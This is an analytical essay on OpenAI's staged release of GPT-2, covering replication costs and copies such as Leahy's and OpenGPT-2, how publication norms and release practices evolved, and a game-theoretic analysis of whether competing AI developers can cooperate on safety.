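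The most successful operation OpenAI has disrupted relied little on machine-written propaganda. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, rates a Russian operation in Latin America at Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads. No operation OpenAI had previously disrupted had reached that level. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also ran a sham research centre, and according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what it published was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report came closer to the 2019 forecast, placing almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

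These reports are biased, because they cover only people who used OpenAI's models and got caught, and because OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of its products achieves little. A skilled group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in them. Still, the reports describe thousands of fake accounts and years of attempts with models far better than GPT-2, and the usual obstacle was finding an audience. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 would have overcome that obstacle in 2019. OpenAI was right about what people would try, but it expected them to try it sooner than they did, and it overestimated how much the cost of writing was holding propagandists back.

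### What would settle it

OpenAI's argument depended on how much labour GPT-2 saved, which nobody has measured. Solaiman and colleagues identified the right comparison, between the time and skill needed to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality with the model and without it. An experimenter could still test this, since all four versions are public. One group of writers would produce fake comments or phishing messages by hand, and other groups would use the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models. If the 1.5B model cut the time per usable message tenfold and the 774M model only twofold, OpenAI would have had a good reason to hold back the larger model, regardless of the credibility scores. If all the groups took about the same time, the model posed little danger as a labour-saving tool.

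That would show what GPT-2 could have done. To learn what people did with it, researchers would have to search the posts that social media companies removed as coordinated fakes in 2019 and 2020, using modern detectors and the companies' account records. Finding a few operations that switched to GPT-2 and grew as a result would be strong evidence that the fear was justified. If a thorough search found none, even among the state-backed networks that OpenAI could not see at the time, the critics who called the danger minor would have been right about this model.

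## Did holding back the model buy time?

OpenAI could only delay any harm the full GPT-2 might do, because withholding it would protect nobody once someone else published an equivalent model. The length of the delay depended on how much such a model cost to build, who was willing to build one, and whether they published it.

### What a copy would cost

OpenAI did not say how much hardware it had used, so Howard worked out an estimate the day after the announcement. The earlier GPT had kept eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) busy for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. He guessed that OpenAI had since learned to train faster, that the new model needed longer training, and that these two changes cancelled out. That left 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon was renting out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten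 of them for 30 days would cost, in dollars,

$$7.34\times 24\times 30\times 10\approx 53{,}000$$

Howard expected trial and error to double this in practice, which is how he arrived at roughly $100,000.

He also described a cheaper way, which was to buy eight GPUs and a computer to hold them for about $20,000 and train for ten months. Even someone who started that day would have finished in December, a month after OpenAI published the full model, so this method would not have given anyone the model before OpenAI did.

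### The student who changed his mind

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5B model. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

Leahy had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with a transformer before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google lent him its own AI chips, called TPUs, for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy told Shevlane that he had basically given up for lack of memory when Google's staff asked what he was working on. When he said GPT-2, they offered him a much larger cluster. He valued the computing power he used at around $43,000, close to Howard's estimate before doubling.

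He had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that GPT-2's air of mystery had attracted him, because for a hacker "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing".

OpenAI answered Leahy's email almost immediately, and Clark and two of the model's developers talked to him for about an hour. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, using Russia's disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Afterward, Leahy was more worried but still inclined to publish.

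Buck Shlegeris then persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. He didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. But if a later system turned out to be dangerous, he argued, its developers would need time to study it without being rushed or ridiculed, and researchers could start accepting such delays now. Leahy agreed completely. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

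By then he also knew that it was a poor copy. In *Addendum* (2019), published the same day, he compares its perplexity (lower is better) with GPT-2's:

| Test | GPT-2 1.5B | Leahy's 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's LAMBADA score was worse than the pre-GPT-2 record of 99, and he doubted that his model wrote as well as even the 124M version of GPT-2. Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text.

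So Leahy's restraint did not keep a dangerous model from the public, and some people doubted his reasons. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Leahy's own announcement, drew comments calling his decision symbolic. One commenter suggested that he had wanted a dignified way out after an embarrassing result. Another thought the arguments had worked because friendly, high-status people made them. The post's writer replied that an hour with OpenAI's high-status staff had not changed Leahy's mind. That answers the second commenter well but not the first, since Leahy learned of the poor scores in the same week that he reversed his decision. He did think that others could use his model as a shortcut to a better one. He published it only after OpenAI had released the original, and he called it "inferior" in his project notes, listed on Ecosyste.ms.

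### The copies that came out

The first successful public copy appeared on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M version. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, built it with advice from two researchers there.

*OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the students' method. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done, then removed near-duplicates and very short documents. For training, they adapted the code that the Grover team had published in May and kept most of its settings. Grover's developers had meant to help defenders, but their code also made GPT-2 easier to copy. The students asked GPT-2's developers about details several times and got no answer.

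Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 worth because the students trained ten models. The first turned out to be the best. He thought someone who ran no experiments and could wait more than a month might train a model for under $10,000.

The students argued for publishing because OpenAI's strategy only worked if GPT-2 was hard to copy. They said that if two beginners could copy it, so could many others, including malicious people, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-made text. This is a stronger reason not to rely on the delay than to end it. The students had shown that people with free use of a very large computer could copy GPT-2, and most spammers didn't have one. They removed the need for such a computer by putting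 the weights online, along with a web page where visitors could generate text.

By Shevlane's account, OpenGPT-2's perplexity was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than the 774M version's. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Salesforce's researchers argued that publishing CTRL would let others check the work and prepare defences, and that scientists' voluntary restraint was inadequate for governing misuse. They asked users not to use the model for harm but admitted that the request had no legal force. They had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

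In August, the GPU maker NVIDIA had announced Megatron, a much larger model of the GPT-2 type with 8.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA did not release the weights, but it published the training code. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use this code to train such a model.

### How many months, and for whom

OpenAI kept models of this quality out of general circulation for a little over six months, from GPT-2's announcement to the release of OpenGPT-2. For the remaining two and a half months before 5 November, anyone could download a slightly weaker version of what OpenAI was withholding. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait 4 to 7 months for a similar model. The lower figure fits the largest Grover model, which researchers could get by email from late May after very light vetting.

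| Who wanted a model like the full GPT-2 | Earliest realistic way to get one | Time after 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| A state or large company | Train its own | About 2 to 3 months, if it started at once |
| A researcher, or someone who could pass for one | Ask for the largest Grover | About 3½ months |
| Anyone able to run a downloaded model | OpenGPT-2 | Just over 6 months |
| Anyone who needed OpenAI's own version | The November release | Nearly 9 months |

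The first row is an inference. Howard expected copying the model to take at least a couple of months, and the Grover team started in April and finished in late May. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though some of those copies may have been as weak as Leahy's.

The delay was therefore longest for people who could use a model but not train one. As far as OpenAI could tell, these people discussed misuse but didn't attempt it, so the six-month delay may have prevented very little. It would have delayed a government planning a disinformation campaign, the case that worried Howard most, by perhaps three months.

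Six months was still longer than several critics had predicted. Lipton had expected a month or two, and a professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in that time. They judged the difficulty fairly well but didn't allow for other developers holding back their own models. The largest Grover existed in May, and in June researchers at Facebook and Harvard described a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they did not publish. If the Grover team had put everything online in May, the delay would have been about three and a half months, so nearly half of the time OpenAI gained came from other developers' decisions.

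Defenders made some use of the time. Besides Grover's detectors, Gehrmann and others published GLTR, a tool that shows readers how predictable each word of a text is. According to Solaiman and colleagues, GLTR raised untrained people's accuracy at recognising machine-made text from 54% to 72%. It is less clear whether the delay helped such work, because researchers had more time but most of them lacked access to the model they needed to study. By November, OpenAI no longer thought secrecy could work for GPT-2, since motivated people could replicate the model anyway.

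### Did withholding provoke the copying?

Looking back in 2024, Clark thought the slow release had "just spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing models like GPT-2, because people saw OpenAI break with a custom and wanted to correct that. He gave CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples, and suspected there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had just published the model.

In August 2019 OpenAI had been more hopeful. It said that Grover's developers and Hugging Face, a language technology company, had adopted a similar staged approach, and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Solaiman and colleagues also cited Grover as an example of caution.

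Grover is on both lists. A team can build a model because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and still be careful about publishing it. Zellers thought OpenAI did harm by keeping the larger versions of GPT-2 from researchers, which fits Clark's view that people wanted to correct the decision. But his group's restraint was weaker evidence of caution than OpenAI supposed. Zellers told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the largest Grover, and that he held it back at first because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way".

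Clark's explanation fits what Leahy and the Brown students said themselves. Leahy wanted the forbidden thing, and the students wrote that they were replicating the full model because OpenAI had not released it. The explanation fits CTRL and Megatron less well. Salesforce wanted a model users could steer, and NVIDIA wanted to show how to train very large models on its chips, so both had reasons to go ahead whatever OpenAI did. Google had a commercial motive too. Gokaslan said GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's TPUs, because for a while it was much easier to train such a model on them than on NVIDIA's hardware.

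Clark's suspicion is almost true by definition for exact copies, since people have little reason to spend $50,000 rebuilding a model they can download. A more interesting question is whether a public warning attracts more copying than quietly keeping a model closed. Leahy's later career suggests that keeping a model closed may be enough to prompt it. OpenAI also withheld GPT-3's weights, though it sold access to the model. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3* reports that Leahy became a spokesman for EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open equivalent.

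The teams' own records could distinguish between these explanations. A project with a plan or a hardware application from before 14 February 2019 was not a reaction to OpenAI, but one that began after the team asked for GPT-2's weights and didn't get them probably was. Once a rival model was public, a team worried about misuse would at least have reconsidered the risk before publishing, while a team that had held back out of politeness would have had no further reason to wait.

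Even if Clark is right, the copies did not spread access to GPT-2 more than an immediate release would have, since that would have given everyone the full model in February. Any copying that the delay provoked only shortened the delay. It could have done additional harm only by producing something that an open GPT-2 would not have supplied, such as a model built specifically to write fake news.

### The falling price

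Clark also doubted that anyone could have controlled such models for long, because they became so cheap to train. He took a public estimate of $50,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and doubled it to be careful. For 2024 his rough calculation gave $250, or $500 when doubled. Either way the price had fallen by a factor of 200 in five years. If it fell at a steady rate, it halved about every eight months:

$$\frac{60\text{ months}}{\log_2 200}\approx 7.8\text{ months}$$

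At that rate, the price of a copy would have more than halved between OpenAI's announcement and its final release.

Clark's figure for 2024 is calculated rather than taken from an actual training run, and it may be too low. *midGPT* (Landolfi, Jiang and Zhou, 2023) reports reproducing the 124M version in eight hours for $2,250. That model is about a twelfth the size of the full GPT-2, yet six months before Clark's figure it cost nine times his lower estimate. But the run used an older generation of Google's chips, and prices also vary with the rental rate and the length of training.

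Many of the lower cost figures are for small models or don't specify a size. Willison wrote in June 2024 that training a "GPT-2 class" model cost around $20, and *Train a GPT2 model with JAX on TPU for free* (Wei, 2025) shows how to train one on hardware that Google lends at no charge. Neither figure can be compared with the 2019 figure of $50,000 unless the model is the 1.5B version.

| Date | Version | Cost | Basis |
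|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 1.5B | $53,000, perhaps double | Howard's estimate from rental prices |
| June 2019 | 1.5B (weak copy) | $43,000 | Leahy's valuation of free hardware |
| August 2019 | 1.5B | $50,000 | Gokaslan and colleagues' estimate at cloud prices |
| December 2023 | 124M | $2,250 | Landolfi and colleagues' reproduction |
| June 2024 | 1.5B | $250 to $500 | Clark's rough calculation |

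Cheap hardware does not guarantee a faithful copy, as Leahy found in 2019. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) describes one person's attempt to rebuild the smallest version on rented GPUs. The rebuilt model matched both OpenAI's weights and an earlier reproduction by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. But it did not reproduce the original's results on LAMBADA or WikiText, even though OpenAI had published that version more than six years earlier.

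## Did the decision change how other researchers publish?

Besides delaying one model by a few months, OpenAI hoped the staged release would lead other developers to start considering misuse before publishing, and that this would be a habit by the time models became more dangerous. This required rules that researchers could accept, and developers willing to follow them even when a rival might publish first.

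### The search for rules

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the announcement, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner at which researchers played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group considered an invented breakthrough, such as a program that generates video or finds security flaws, and discussed whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. Twenty researchers then answered a short survey, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019). One group thought openness was best in almost every case, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules instead of each laboratory writing its own, as OpenAI had just done.

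Part of the problem was that people argued about whether to release a model, as if there were only two choices. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, split the decision into three:

- **What to release:** anything from a description of the idea to the code, the training data, the trained model or a finished program.
- **When:** at once, on a fixed date, after regular reviews, after an outside event such as a replication, or in stages of increasing power.
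- **To whom:** everyone, people who apply, people who have passed a general check, or an informal circle of trusted groups.

OpenAI used several of the timing options for GPT-2, starting with a promised review and then switching to stages.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also distinguished three ways research can help someone do harm. A finished program is a product hazard, because people with no technical skill can use it. Models, code and training data are a data hazard, because people with some skill can use them. Publicity is an attention hazard, because it can give people an idea they would not have had. OpenAI reduced the data hazard in February by withholding the larger models, but forum discussions about misuse suggested that its press campaign had increased the attention hazard. It is hard to reduce both hazards together, since websites may not prepare for fake text until someone publicizes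 the risk.

At the dinner, many participants said it was easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it. Preventing harm at the planning stage is hard with language models. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that some fields have goals that are dangerous in themselves. A program that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them, and its developer can't aim for only one.

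Solaiman and colleagues ended OpenAI's November report by recommending that developers build frameworks for weighing harms against benefits, create legal and technical arrangements that let many outsiders study a model's risks, and talk to each other about unpublished work. These recommendations follow directly from the difficulties OpenAI had with GPT-2. But the field still had to invent these practices, and the recommendations didn't include criteria for when to withhold a model.

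In June 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began a joint project on publication norms. It led to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published almost two years later, in 2021. The paper recommends that researchers report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and make discussing consequences normal. It also recommends that heads of laboratories review those consequences earlier and praise people who point out bad ones. Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought about consequences, and should set up a separate panel of experts to judge papers that look dangerous.

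The document lists staged release as only one of three ways to publish such a paper, alongside removing parts of it and sharing the code only with vetted people. The Partnership on AI called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a pilot and acknowledged that the community had reached no consensus. It also warned panels not to judge a paper's danger only by the risks its authors admit, because that would teach authors to disclose less.

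The other pilot it named, at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, probably reached more researchers. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and the following year it introduced a checklist. GPT-2 may have helped make these requirements acceptable, but the idea was older. The Partnership on AI traces its own advice on peer review to a proposal that computer scientists published in March 2018, eleven months before OpenAI announced the model.

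### Testing the comparison with computer security

OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Its opponents also cited security practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting much longer. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in security research.

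Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds. (They were not complete outsiders. Allan Dafoe had co-written the *Malicious Use* report, and they thank Brundage and Clark for comments.) Publishing dangerous research helps both attackers and defenders, so they listed what determines which side gains more. The main factors look quite different for a software flaw and for GPT-2:

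| Factor | Typical software flaw | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | States and large companies could train a model, but most spammers could not |
| Can attackers use what is published? | Easily, if it includes working attack code | Yes, with some programming skill |
| Do defenders learn anything new? | Yes, if the vendor didn't know about the flaw | Little about the danger, which OpenAI had announced, but more about recognising the text |
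| Does a good defence exist? | Usually a complete repair within weeks | Detectors that make too many mistakes to work alone |
| Is the defence cheap to spread? | Yes, often by automatic update | No, since each website must run a detector and readers must change their habits |

The last two rows matter most, and they support EFF's objection that no vendor can fix a society's vulnerability to fake news. Generated text exploits our habit of assuming that a person wrote what we read. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. Recognising people by voice is usually sensible, and no update can change that habit. We could become more suspicious, but then we would also distrust true information.

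This undermines Gokaslan's point about the one-month delay. Security researchers can set a short deadline because vendors can usually fix a flaw within weeks. When no fix is coming, the comparison supports neither a one-month delay nor OpenAI's nine-month delay, and a developer that waits for society to be ready could delay release indefinitely.

Some security flaws are also hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete fix was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a clash of cultures, because the researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal. GPT-2 is more like the locks than like a typical software bug.

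Who gains most from a publication depends on what it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves. A new scientific insight mostly helps strong laboratories that hadn't quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because strong laboratories can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. By publishing its paper and withholding the larger weights, OpenAI therefore helped the most capable groups and held back less capable ones, as the replications of 2019 confirmed.

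The usual reply is that a model that writes fake text can also help to detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that an attacker can use a detector too. The Grover team found that after they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. And the companies that most need defences, such as Facebook, employ enough AI researchers to build their own generators.

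Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and chose to leave out what publication does for science and the economy. That omission matters for GPT-2. OpenAI found almost no misuse, and defenders could train detectors on its published samples without the weights, so releasing the full model probably made little difference to security either way. If so, the decision should rest on the benefits to research, which favour releasing the model, as critics wanted. OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019.

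Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ignore that possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. OpenAI did the opposite when it counted likely replication as a reason to release the 355M version. But the rule is worth following only if enough others follow it, because a laboratory that holds back alone while its rivals publish within weeks gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents very little harm.

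### Who held back in 2019

Some researchers changed how they published for a few months. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), Crootof, a law professor, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to get others to adopt a new norm, and listed developers it had already influenced. Her list is much the same as the one in OpenAI's August update, and she thanks Brundage and Clark for conversations, so the two lists shouldn't count as independent evidence.

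The details of each case are more informative:

| Developer | What it limited in 2019 | Connection with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (May) | Released a chatbot demonstration but kept back the large model | The demonstration was based on GPT-2 |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (May) | Gave the largest Grover only to researchers who applied | Rowan Zellers named OpenAI as an inspiration |
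| AI21 Labs (July) | Published only the 345M version of its text generator, HAIM | It chose the size to match the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 |

Zellers wrote in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that sharing the largest model with researchers was "in part inspired by" OpenAI's experiment. By then more than 30 research teams had it. But he argued for openness in the rest of the article. He thought that Grover's danger was limited, that a serious attacker could easily find the $35,000 it cost to train, and that researchers needed the weights. He was also unhappy with his own group's procedure, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the group had made up the rules by itself. He suggested that researchers might examine a smaller model's code before reviewers voted on releasing the large one.

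Zellers copied OpenAI's caution without sharing its assessment of the danger. People often follow norms they wouldn't have invented, but norms followed this way are fragile. His group dropped the restriction in September.

AI21's restraint was weaker still. A company that publishes no model larger than those already public will never be the first to release a dangerous one, but once a less careful developer publishes a larger model, the limit rises for everyone who follows the rule.

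Salesforce is the hardest case to classify. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* (2019) describes how the company consulted the Partnership on AI and outside members of its own ethics council before publishing CTRL in full. Solaiman and colleagues present this as a trial of the processes that the Partnership was developing. Salesforce followed OpenAI's norm if that meant considering misuse and explaining the decision, but not if it meant starting with a small model and waiting. Clark had said in February that he would be satisfied with a real discussion, so OpenAI could fairly count CTRL as a partial success, though a much smaller one than getting others to delay.

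Others had withheld AI research before OpenAI did. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that the developers of Face2Face, a program from about three years earlier that changes people's expressions in video, chose not to share their code. They also quote a 2019 policy document in which Google says it reviews the potential for abuse before making research available. OpenAI added a public explanation and, from May, a staged release process that others could copy.

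### From staged release to paid access

OpenAI chose which outsiders studied GPT-2, a weakness that proposals after 2019 tried to address. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large models that people adapt to many purposes, recommends that outside auditors examine such models during a staged release. A neutral "staged release board" would decide who got early access, so auditors could publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would exclude them next time.

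In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* a review board that would develop norms for giving outside researchers access to models and help developers coordinate. The next month, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 jointly published practices for companies that deploy language models, which covered banning harmful uses, reducing accidental harm and working with the people a model affects. OpenAI had wanted an agreement between competitors since 2019, but this one was mainly about running models as a service. The earlier question of when to publish weights hardly arose, because all three companies sold access to their models.

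AI21 is one example of how the practice changed. In 2019 it limited the size of the model it published. In 2021 it offered its far larger Jurassic-1 models through a website, on terms it set, and VentureBeat reported that anyone could try them without a waiting list, unlike OpenAI's.

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report, had moved to Hugging Face when she sorted these methods into a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

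| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat service for entering requests | Midjourney |
| API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
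| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit a system more thoroughly toward the open end, but its developer has less control over misuse. Staged release fits poorly in this order because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe what people can do with a model. GPT-2 started close to the closed end and ended up downloadable, but Solaiman classified each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 stays at the second level. Ovadya and Whittlestone avoid this problem by asking about content, timing and recipients separately, though their approach is harder to chart.

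Solaiman charted how developers released systems from 2018 to 2022. They mostly released language models openly until GPT-2, and limited or closed access became more common afterwards, especially for powerful models from large companies. Developers generally still released models with fewer than six billion parameters fairly openly. In 2023 she wrote that there was still no general standard for responsible release and no body to set one.

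The charts show that the field changed after GPT-2, but they don't prove that OpenAI caused the change. Models also became much more expensive to train and more valuable to sell in those years, and either would have given companies a reason to keep the weights private. Crootof, like the *Malicious Use* report, warned about self-interested secrecy, and suggested that developers disclose what a system can do so that outsiders can judge their stated reasons for withholding it.

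Staged release also differs from ordinary secrecy in that it ends with publication. A company that withholds its weights indefinitely and sells access has not copied what OpenAI did with GPT-2, whatever reasons it gives.

### The return of open weights

Stability AI tried a similar staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman cites this as a warning that staged release depends on keeping the weights secure in the meantime. In this case, the leak only made the weights public earlier than planned.

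Some of the best-known examples of OpenAI's influence were developers who later became connected with the movement for open weights. Hugging Face kept back its large model in 2019, and Connor Leahy, who kept his copy of GPT-2 private, later became a spokesman for EleutherAI. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) names both Hugging Face and EleutherAI among the developers that frequently release models openly.

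Staged release survived as an option. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) lists it among the measures a company's ethics board could require. Its definition is stricter than OpenAI's practice, since larger models follow only if nobody observes meaningful misuse of the smaller ones. But the debate had largely moved to other questions. Seger (2023) points out that people who download a model can disable its safeguards. GPT-2 had no safeguards, so this problem hardly arose with it.

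*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommends judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what closed models or older technology already make possible. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in November 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version already public. Agreement on this method did not settle how openness affects society, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues still found "widespread disagreement" on that question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

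In 2026 developers remain divided over how much to release. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and have withheld some models from the general public altogether. Other developers, especially in China, publish the weights of models that are some months behind.

GPT-2's influence is easiest to establish for 2019, when developers named it, built on it or matched its size. For the later closed models, internal records might show whether anyone proposed publishing the weights and who objected. OpenAI's example mattered if the objections came from staff who were concerned about misuse and cited GPT-2, but probably didn't if they came from the sales department. OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025, when it released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day instead of starting with the smaller one.

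## Can competing developers agree to be careful?

OpenAI gained about six months by withholding the full GPT-2, and nearly half of that time depended on other developers holding back their own models. In July 2019 OpenAI's policy team published a general account of this problem, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Askell, Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2019) ask why competing companies might spend too little on safety and what would make them willing to spend more. They use "responsible development" to mean testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it, so the paper covers more than publication.

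### Why companies may spend too little on safety

In most industries, companies have three selfish reasons to be careful: customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think all three are weaker for AI.

Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Even the developers often can't explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad plan if a failure might be catastrophic.

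Lawsuits work best when one company clearly harms one person. AI can also harm people who never bought it, in ways that are hard to trace. Askell and colleagues mention reduced trust in online sources, which people also feared from GPT-2. Someone who stops believing product reviews can hardly sue the developer of a text generator. If a disaster costs more than a company owns, the company has little financial reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay.

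Few laws dealt specifically with AI in 2019. Regulators knew less about the technology than the companies did, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

Being careful takes time and money, and the first company to market may win customers, data and staff that later ones can't get. If one company cuts its testing to save time, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs too. If they do, they all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if they all kept up their testing. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also benefit from being first, avoid this kind of race mainly because regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker.

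Their analysis is deliberately pessimistic. They treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this, and assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that it may not, because a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

### A game with two developers

Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which each of two developers chooses whether to be careful. They use letters for the payoffs, but the illustrative numbers below are easier to follow. Developer A's payoff comes first.

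| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. A can then expect

$$\text{careful: } 3p+1(1-p)=1+2p$$

$$\text{hasty: } 4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$$

A gets exactly 1 more by rushing, whatever A believes about B. B is in the same position, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both rush and get 2, although both could have had 3 by being careful.

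Suppose customers start to avoid untested products, so that a developer who rushes alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. A's expected payoff from haste falls to 2 + 0.5*p*, and A does at least as well by being careful if *p* is at least 2/3. Askell and colleagues call this factor Low Advantage. Suppose also that some customers pay extra for a tested product, so that a developer who is careful alone gets 1.5 instead of 1. This factor, Low Exposure, lowers the required probability to 1/2.

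In general, let *a* be the payoff when both are careful, *b* the payoff for being careful alone, *c* the payoff for being hasty alone, and *d* the payoff when both are hasty. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, being careful pays when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{d-b}{(d-b)+(a-c)}$$

(A footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c*, but its main table and its inequality are correct.)

The paper has five factors in all. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers. The Low Exposure row keeps the Low Advantage change, and each of the last three rows starts from the game with both changes.

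| Factor | Change in the game | Required *p* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Advantage | Hasty alone: 4 → 2.5 | 2/3 | A maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard, because its connectors won't fit most devices |
| Low Exposure | Careful alone: 1 → 1.5 | 1/2 | The EU requires lead-free solder, so manufacturers there lose little if a rival keeps using lead |
| Shared Upside | Both careful: 3 → 3.5 | 1/3 | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to discuss their methods |
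| Shared Downside | Both hasty: 2 → 1.75 | 1/3 | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry created and funded its own inspectorate |
| High Trust | None; A becomes more confident in B | 1/2 | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety |

Trust makes developers more careful only under some payoffs. In the original game it makes no difference. If we raise the payoff for being careful alone to 1.5 but leave the payoff for being hasty alone at 4, trust makes haste more attractive. Rushing then beats being careful by 0.5 if A is sure that B will rush, and by 1 if A is sure that B will be careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that trust can have this effect in some games. So a rival's promise to be careful does little to help while breaking such a promise is still the most profitable choice.

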